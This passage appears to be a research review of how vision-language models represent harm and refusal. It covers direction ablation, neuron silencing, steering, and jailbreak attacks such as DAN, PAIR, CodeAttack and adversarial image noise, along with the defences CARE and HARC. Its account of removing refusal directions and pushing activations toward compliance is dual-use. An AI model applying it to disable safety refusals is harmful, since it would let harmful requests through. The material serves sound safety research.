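In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used generalised eigenvalue decomposition to find up to several hundred directions that distinguish harmful from safe inputs. They removed the first k directions from a single layer and counted stock refusal phrases. They tested text directions at layer 12 and visual directions at layer 20. The table shows the fall in refusals for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percentage points, and the last column is the visual result minus the random result.

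| Directions removed | Text | Random, text layer | Visual | Random, visual layer | Visual minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 | 28 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 | 27 |

The team concludes that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50. They argue that this difference remains after accounting for the random control, because the visual effect minus the control's effect grows from 22 points with five directions to 28 points with 50.

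But removing the first visual direction lowers refusals by 25 points more than removing a random one, and this net effect stays between 22 and 28 points up to 100 directions. Growth in the random control matches most of the total drop's growth from 30 to 53 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these figures suggest that one visual direction accounts for nearly all of the net effect and that removing more mostly disturbs the model.

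Removing more directions also reduced refusals of harmful images further in three other models. Removing 50 directions instead of five increased the drop in refusals from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, from 4 to 19 in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 13 to 22 in Qwen3-VL-32B. Without random controls for these models, we can't tell whether the extra directions carry safety information or whether removing them simply disrupts the model. Disruption alone is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-VL-2B because the increase was so large.

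The most useful experiment here would remove the text directions while the model responds to harmful pictures. Li and colleagues appear to have tested text directions only on refusals of text, and visual directions only on refusals of pictures, so the subspace results don't show whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction.

### Why the text directions had so little effect

A fall of 5 to 7 points is surprisingly small, given that Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals in text models by ablating a single direction. Silencing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 105 text neurons removed 85 percent of its refusals of harmful text, so the model isn't unusually resistant to such interventions.

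The difference probably comes mostly from where the signals were removed. Arditi and colleagues ablated their direction at every layer and token position, so no later layer could restore it. Li and colleagues removed their directions at only one layer, so later layers could still read the harmful request through attention and write the refusal signal back into the residual stream. Removing the text neurons, which were spread over several layers, left fewer opportunities for this recovery.

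The two methods also choose directions differently. Arditi and colleagues tested candidate directions for their effect on refusal, whereas the decomposition chooses directions by how well they distinguish two sets of activations. A common version of it, used in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026), finds the directions u with the largest ratio

(variance of harmful inputs along u) / (variance of benign inputs along u)

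This ratio can miss a difference between averages. Suppose three harmful prompts have components of 9, 10 and 11 along a direction, and three benign prompts have components of 0, 1 and 2. The direction separates the groups perfectly, but the ratio is only 1 because both groups have the same variance around their own averages. If Li and colleagues used this version, the first few directions, which they removed, may not include the ordinary refusal direction.

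Differences in baselines also make the comparison harder. Arditi and colleagues started with models that refused nearly all the harmful requests. Li and colleagues report how much the rate of stock phrases fell for each set of directions but not the starting rate, which limits how far it could fall.

Removing text-derived directions at a single layer had a large effect in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Removing five directions from layer 20 lowered refusals by 48 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 52. The weak effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is therefore poor evidence that text-derived directions matter little in VLMs generally.

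### Neurons and directions

The neuron results can't simply stand in for a test of the refusal direction. An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

MLP(x) = g₁u₁w₁ + g₂u₂w₂ + … + gₙuₙwₙ

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are two numbers that the neuron computes from its input, and wᵢ is the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream. Li and colleagues call gᵢ and uᵢ separate neurons. Fixing gᵢ at its safe average ḡᵢ changes the component along the refusal direction by

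(ḡᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ(wᵢ·r̂)

If wᵢ is perpendicular to r̂, fixing the neuron's activation doesn't directly change the refusal component, although it may change it through later layers. If wᵢ points along r̂, the neuron may be one of the sources of the refusal signal. Li and colleagues don't compare their neurons with a refusal direction, so silencing the text neurons could stop refusals of harmful pictures through that direction or in some other way. Measuring wᵢ·r̂ for each text neuron would be an easy first check.

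The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict with the findings of Guo and colleagues, who computed a separate refusal direction for each modality in *Omni-SafetyBench*. The directions were similar, especially at the final layer, and the team concluded that the text direction largely corresponds to one shared by all modalities. Text and pictures could use mostly different neurons and still produce activations that point the same way.

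The similarity at the final layer is also weaker evidence of a shared cause than it looks. At that layer, the model is about to choose its first word, and refusals of text and of pictures often start with the same words. Their activations should therefore be similar there even if different processes in the model led to the refusals. Similar directions in the middle layers would be stronger evidence.

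### Refusals for lack of evidence

VLMs also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues found that ablating a safety direction in text models nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 30 to 50 percent for some other kinds of prompt, including requests the model can't fulfil and questions with no definite answer. A VLM asked to list the steps in a confusing photograph may refuse for a similar reason.

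Two studies computed directions from abstentions on harmless questions about images. *When Safety Overrides Vision* asked three VLMs questions from ordinary visual tests and instructed them to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. It took the activations at the first generated token and subtracted the average for answered questions from the average for abstentions.

They then subtracted this whole vector from the model's activations, which is negative steering rather than ablation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, abstentions on VQA-v2, a set of open-ended questions about photographs, fell from 32 to 9 percent. Correct answers rose from 63 to 81 percent and wrong answers from 5 to 10 percent, so most of the recovered answers were right. The subtraction had more effect in later layers than earlier ones.

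Results were weaker on POPE, which asks whether specific objects are in an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions fell from 56 to 1 percent, but correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong answers by 30. Since POPE questions have yes-or-no answers, the recovered answers were about as accurate as guesses. The team argues that models can still get the answer from the image when they abstain, but the POPE results support this less than the VQA-v2 results do. The main results also lack a random control, so some of the drop in abstentions could come from disturbing the model.

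*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* used questions that can't be answered from the image. Its direction was the average activation for questions the model naturally refused, minus the average for questions it answered. The researchers matched the two groups by question type, so the direction is less likely to represent the subject of the question instead of the refusal.

They added this direction to three VLMs under seven combinations of instructions. Refusals rose in all 21 cases, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. In the two conditions with controls, the direction produced 4.9 to 11.9 points more refusals than a random direction or one computed from shuffled labels. Between 43 and 82 percent of the new refusals cited missing or inadequate evidence. At most 1.1 percent of the questions went from being answered to being refused on safety grounds. The models still answered all 704 requests to describe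 an image.

This experiment is better controlled, but it only tests addition. Neither study tests whether the text safety direction affects these abstentions, or whether the abstention directions affect refusals of harmful pictures. But they show why a removal test should record the reason for each refusal. If a model refuses a picture of a bomb because it can't make out the object, ablating a harmfulness or safety direction may not stop the refusal. An experimenter who only counts refusals could then wrongly conclude that pictures bypass that direction.

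### Unsafe channels

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* looks for components that contribute to unsafe replies. On the paper's measures, Qwen2.5-VL's activations separated safe from unsafe inputs best at layers 12 and 13, close to the layer that Li and colleagues used for text directions. The researchers then blocked attention, the MLPs or a set of key layers and measured attack success on the physical-harm category of MM-SafetyBench.

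| What was blocked | Harmful text | Rendered text | Generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 59% | 33% |
| Attention | 59% | 65% | 32% |
| MLPs | 51% | 53% | 31% |
| Key layers | 56% | 58% | 39% |

Blocking the MLPs made attacks slightly less successful for all three kinds of input. This could still be consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that most text safety neurons are in MLPs, because an MLP can contain neurons that help the model refuse and many more that help it understand and answer the request. Blocking the key layers raised attack success by 6 points for pictures and 1 point for text. Those layers may matter more for refusing pictures, although the difference is small and the test counts harmful replies instead of refusals.

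The paper's defence, CARE, removes 256 directions along which harmful inputs vary much more than benign ones, then adds back a component computed from benign inputs. It cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL from 69.4 to 3.3 percent when the images contained unrestricted adversarial noise (pixel changes optimised to make the model comply). Removing harm-related directions made the model safer in this study but made a model from the same family refuse less in Li and colleagues' experiment.

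Both results are possible if the directions contain information about the harmful request. Without that information, a model might neither refuse the request nor give useful help with it. CARE doesn't work only in this way, because it also raised refusals of harmless but difficult prompts from 15.1 to 21.9 percent. But if removing the directions from a model processing a harmful picture reduces refusals, this could mean that the model has lost its safety signal or that it no longer recognises the harm.

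## Can a model register harm in a picture without refusing?

A VLM can probably register harm in a picture without refusing. Text models can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, and VLMs sometimes name a danger in a photograph before helping with it. However, a brief search found no study that tests a text-derived harmfulness direction on harmful pictures. The evidence comes from text, video, and requests that are harmful only when the picture and the words are combined.

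### Unrecognised harm and blocked refusals

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of someone assembling a pipe bomb with the request "List the steps of the activity shown in the image," and it lists them. The model may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so without the harmfulness signal raising the refusal signal. Measuring the model's activations along both directions could distinguish these cases. The table gives the expected change along each direction from a safe picture to a harmful one.

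| Inside the model | Harmfulness component | Refusal component | If we add the harmfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't represent the harm | No rise | No rise | It refuses, if the link to refusal works |
| It represents the harm, but the link fails | Clear rise | No rise | Little changes |
| The link works, but too weakly | Clear rise | Small rise | It refuses if the addition is large enough |

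A model can recognize what is in a picture and still fail to represent the harm. The model that gave advice on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item" had correctly identified the item as a firearm. Its reply doesn't show whether it treated the firearm as an ordinary object or registered a danger that had no effect on its decision.

A direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal can't distinguish them either, which limits what MARS's separation score can show. *V-DEAL* (2026), a study of video safety, has a related problem. It computes a refusal direction by comparing refused samples with other samples, then measures activations along it. Harmful videos with benign questions usually scored lower than harmful text questions. *V-DEAL* argues that weak understanding of the videos doesn't fully explain this, and that models more likely fail to turn a recognised risk into a strong refusal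 signal. But a model that understands what happens in a video without representing it as harmful would also have a low refusal score.

*Streaming Tax* (2026) reports behavioural evidence of both failures. It compared VLMs adapted for live video with the offline models they came from. The adapted models refused or safely deflected fewer harmful requests about videos, and 77 to 98 percent of each model's decline in refusals came from requests that it flagged as harmful but still didn't refuse. But for one of them, AURA, changes in what it flagged explained most of the decline on image requests from HarmBench, so the same model can lose refusals in either way.

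These results don't isolate visual harm, because the team could also run the video requests as text alone. In five of the model pairs, adding "These are frames of a video." to the text widened the gap in refusals by 12 to 26 points. Also, flagging a request is an output of the model and may not match what the model represents while answering.

### Which token should carry the harm?

Zhao and colleagues compared several positions in text prompts and found that activations clustered by harmfulness most clearly at the last token of the instruction. This makes sense for text because that token can attend to all of the harmful words.

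With a neutral request, the last instruction token might be the full stop after "shown in the image." The harmfulness component at that token can reflect the picture only if attention carries information there from the image tokens. Otherwise, it will be the same for a picture of a bomb and a picture of a birthday cake, though the model may still represent the harm elsewhere. The template tokens can attend directly to the image, so the information can reach the reply without passing through the full stop.

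The order of the inputs also matters, because tokens can attend only to earlier positions. If the text comes before the image, the last instruction token can't contain information about the image. A harmfulness score measured at that token would be the same whatever the image, which an experimenter could mistake for a failure to recognise harm.

A fair test should place the image first and read several positions:

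- the image tokens, individually as well as on average
- the words that refer to the picture, such as "activity" and "image"
- the last instruction token
- each template token before the reply
- the first few tokens of the reply

Each token position needs its own baseline, measured on safe pictures with the same text. Results at the image tokens need the most caution, because a direction computed at the end of text instructions may not have the same meaning there. If the harmfulness component doesn't rise at the image tokens, the model may still represent the harm there in another form, with the component rising only at a later text token.

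Averaging over positions can hide the signal. If a harmful picture raises the component by 6 at one text token and leaves the other eleven unchanged, the average rise is only 0.5. Taking the maximum can instead overstate the signal, because it selects whichever position happens to be high.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) measured cosine similarity with a refusal direction at the last three prompt tokens in Qwen3-VL-32B and took the maximum. In the late layers, this maximum was highest for harmful text and rose moderately for harmful images. The three tokens follow the instruction in Qwen's template, so they are reasonable places to look for refusal. But they exclude the position where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness most clearly, so the moderate rise doesn't show whether the model recognised less harm in the images or passed less of that information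 on to these three tokens.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart in text

How closely the two directions align depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed both from 300 harmful and 300 harmless text prompts, changing only the token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity peaked around layer 12 and fell through layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with a sharper rise at layer 28. (The paper's appendix nevertheless describes Qwen as one of the more entangled of five model families, which is hard to reconcile with these values.)

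Layer 12 is also where Arditi and colleagues found their best refusal direction for the closely related Llama-3 8B, so a refusal direction from that layer may contain a large harmfulness component. If a picture increases activation along such a direction, the model may have recognised harm without becoming more likely to refuse.

Chua and colleagues then measured successful jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama. A persona-based attack called DAN raised the harmfulness component but suppressed the refusal component, as we would expect if a model registers harm but the link to refusal fails. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code, left both components close to their values on benign prompts. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed harmfulness but activated refusal, and the model answered anyway, so a raised refusal component does not guarantee a refusal, even in text.

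Some recognition of harm came later, during the reply. The team also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of replies, then measured each type of attack at the reply token where its signal peaked. Both signals were strong at those tokens for the DAN and PAIR attacks. A VLM might likewise register the harm in a picture only after it has started to answer. But by then it may have written harmful text such as "attach the fuse," which could itself raise the signal. A test of what the model took from the picture can therefore use only the reply tokens that come before any harmful wording.

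HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is also a method for training a model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones, alongside ordinary training to write refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 47 to 6 percent, but that of CodeAttack only from 35 to 29 percent. Chua and colleagues' explanation is that the coupling needs an existing signal to amplify. Similarly, coupling might help a VLM refuse a harmful picture that already produces a harmfulness signal, but do little for one that doesn't. They left multimodal models to future work.

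### Adding recognition without adding refusal

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two signals more directly. They switched off the attention heads most responsible for refusal, trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from benign prompts, and used the classifier's direction as their recognition axis. To find the execution axis, they measured how switching those heads on changed the activations and looked for the part of that change specific to harmful prompts.

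If D_on is the average harmful-minus-benign difference with the heads on, and D_off the difference with them off, the axes roughly follow

recognition ≈ D_off

execution ≈ D_on − D_off

The two axes had a cosine of about −0.9 in early layers, and in deep layers their cosine approached that of random vectors. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a reflex that later separates into two independent signals. However, D_off appears in the expressions for both axes, with opposite signs. If D_on and D_off point in the same direction with lengths 8 and 10, for example, the execution axis points exactly opposite the recognition axis. The early cosine of −0.9 may therefore come partly from how the axes are computed. The deep-layer result is more useful here.

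Their steering experiment also tests the link between recognition and refusal. They added the recognition axis while models answered 100 ambiguous prompts. Qwen2.5-7B interpreted 96 percent of them as harmful and refused about 94 percent of those. Mistral-7B interpreted 74 percent as harmful and refused at a similar rate. Llama-3.1-8B interpreted 42 percent as harmful but refused fewer than a tenth of those, usually writing darker content with a warning instead.

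This is almost the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found, since their harmfulness direction caused refusals far more readily in Llama 3 than in Qwen2. The studies used different model versions, prompts and ways of computing the direction. Wu and colleagues also switched off the refusal heads before computing theirs, which probably removed more of the refusal signal. We can't yet say which model family has the stronger link between the harmfulness direction and refusal, and turning a language model into a VLM could change that link.

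### Which signals reach the refusal decision

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. The harmfulness direction at the instruction token had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions came from the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977, but the contrasts used to compute them there overlap so much that near-identical directions are almost guaranteed. The same model can therefore appear to have one safety signal or two, depending on where a researcher computes the refusal direction.

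Reblitz-Richardson tested which information affects refusal in OLMo-3-7B by copying parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and measuring the change in the model's refusal and moral-judgement signals. The parts came from a "moral subspace" computed from text about right and wrong. Copying 16 of its directions reproduced 66 percent of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal. Copying one harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect on refusal. In this model, refusal seems to depend more on a narrow harm signal than on a broader representation of wrongdoing, a pattern Reblitz-Richardson calls harm-keyed routing.

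If a VLM worked this way, it could represent a photographed act as cruel without producing the signal that leads to refusal. But the evidence is limited, because OLMo refused only about 17 percent of the most severe requests, and a 95 percent interval for a closely related difference between judgement and refusal included zero (−0.07 to 0.39). In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral subspace reproduced 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59 percent of the effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two.

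### Harm from combining an image with text

*Compositional Unalignment* extends the comparison to images using SIUO, a set of 167 image-and-text pairs in which the image and text are each benign alone but dangerous together. In one example, a user who feels cold asks for the warmest spot to put their hands in, and the picture shows a fire.

Unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B replied safely to only 26.3 percent of these pairs. The team therefore fine-tuned it on about 700 refusals of similar pairs and as many helpful answers to benign questions about the same images. The fine-tuned model replied safely to 69.5 percent of the pairs, and to 76.2 percent of the 80 reserved for the main test.

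The researchers looked for directions that detect the combined harm by comparing each dangerous image-text pair with versions that replaced the image, the text or both. They averaged activations over the text tokens after the image and tried nine methods of finding the directions. They then removed the resulting directions at every token in layers 14 to 27. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Coherent replies | Change in safe rate, points |
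|---|---|---|---|
| Four random directions | 0.678 | 95.4% | −10.5 |
| Mass-mean probe | 1.000 | 99.5% | −2.5 |
| Logistic probe | 1.000 | 98.8% | −7.5 |
| Difference of means | 0.829 | 99.1% | −11.7 |
| Top four principal components | 0.804 | 89.8% | −24.1 |
| LEACE | 0.865 | 5.5% | −26.3 |
| RePE | 0.805 | 40.4% | −45 |

The probes detected the harm almost perfectly, but removing their directions barely affected safety. Removing the difference in means lowered the safe rate by 11.7 points, which was only about one reply in 80 more than the random control did. LEACE and RePE, which remove or isolate whole groups of directions, had larger effects but damaged the model's writing. Safe rates include only coherent replies, so the LEACE figure is based on about four replies.

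The team concludes that recognising combined harm and refusing it are causally separate. The results partly support this, but a direction can be excellent for detection and still be a poor target for ablation. A probe may pick out a direction along which activations vary very little, because even a small, consistent difference can separate two groups. Removing that direction changes little and may leave the same information elsewhere. The paper notes that variation along a direction predicts the effect of removing it better than detection accuracy does. INLP provides stronger evidence because it repeatedly finds and removes directions that separate the groups. It also detected the harm perfectly, and ablating its four directions lowered the safe rate by only 2.5 points.

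The random control is also hard to interpret because it removes four directions, while the difference in means is one. Four random directions contain on average about 0.1 percent of the squared length of a 3,584-dimensional activation, so a loss of 10.5 points from removing them is surprisingly large. The difference in means might have looked more effective if the control had removed one random direction.

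### A direction that does change the reply

The same team then looked for a direction based on its effect on the reply. They defined a refusal margin R, which is the average log-probability of several refusal openings minus that of several compliant openings. To isolate the combined harm, they calculated

R(harmful pair) − R(harmful image, benign text) − R(benign image, harmful text) + R(benign pair)

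Here "harmful image" and "harmful text" mean the two parts that become dangerous together. If the four margins are 3, −4, −5 and −6, the result is 3 + 4 + 5 − 6 = 6. The image alone raises the margin by 2, the text alone by 1, and the combination adds another 6.

The team calculated how small changes in the activations would affect this quantity and combined the results from 80 examples into one direction per layer. Pushing the activations along those directions, away from refusal, lowered Qwen's safe rate to 18.7 percent, while 99.6 percent of its replies stayed coherent. The random control left the safe rate at 67.8 percent. So a direction that controls the reply exists, even though the detection methods didn't find it. But this was a strong push towards compliance, like the one Han and colleagues used, so it doesn't show that the direction caused the original refusals.

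The direction also made the model less safe on explicitly harmful text paired with benign images. A direction computed from those explicit requests also lowered safety on the combined requests, but it damaged coherence much more. This suggests the two kinds of refusal share some later processing.

None of these directions comes from text-only prompts, and none of the SIUO tests involves image-only harm. For a neutral request about a harmful picture, the relevant effect is that of the image alone, which the formula above subtracts by design. The fine-tuning also trained the models to refuse these combinations, so the gap between recognition and refusal may reflect that training rather than how VLMs ordinarily respond to pictures.

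### Testing the harmfulness direction on pictures

The closest match from a brief search is *Streaming Tax*, which computes the difference between average activations on 200 harmful AdvBench prompts and 200 harmless Alpaca prompts in its video models. This difference can mix harmfulness with refusal, especially when it is measured just before the reply. A direct test would need separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and pictures that contain all of the harm.

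Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be a good model to start with. When Li and colleagues asked it to list the steps, it refused for many harmful pictures and answered for many others, so an experimenter could compare refusals with answers under the same request. The experimenter would derive both directions from text, at the positions Zhao and colleagues used, and would contrast only harmful prompts to find the refusal direction.

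For each harmful picture, the experimenter would calculate Wang and colleagues' score along both directions, using the matched safe picture as the zero point instead of harmless text. A score of 1 would mean that the component rises as much from the safe picture to the harmful one as it does from harmless text to harmful text. If an answered picture scores 0.8 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal, the model has probably registered the harm without producing a strong refusal signal. If it scores 0.1 for both, the model probably hasn't represented the harm in the same form as text. The experimenter should plot each picture's scores separately, because an average could hide a mix of pictures with strong signals and pictures with none.

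The safe pictures should include alarming objects in harmless scenes, such as a bomb disposal class or a film set with prop guns. Otherwise, higher activation along the harmfulness direction might only reflect the presence of a weapon. The experimenter should also check that the model can name the object and describe what the person is doing.

The next step would be to take harmful pictures that the model answers and raise their harmfulness component to its usual level in pictures the model refuses. If the model then refuses, it probably answered before because the harmfulness signal was too weak. If it still answers, but refuses when the refusal direction is added, the more likely cause is a failure in the link between harmfulness and refusal. Both additions must first cause refusals on text in the same VLM, because testing the harmfulness direction on pictures would show little if it doesn't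 work on text.

The experimenter would take pictures that the model refuses, lower the harmfulness component of each to its value for the matched safe picture, and count how many refusals stop. A random change of the same size would serve as a control. If refusals stop and the refusal component also falls, the model probably refuses those pictures because it registers them as harmful in the same way it registers harmful text. If refusals continue after the harmfulness component falls, the model must have another route from the picture to the refusal, or a backup that the text-derived direction doesn't capture.
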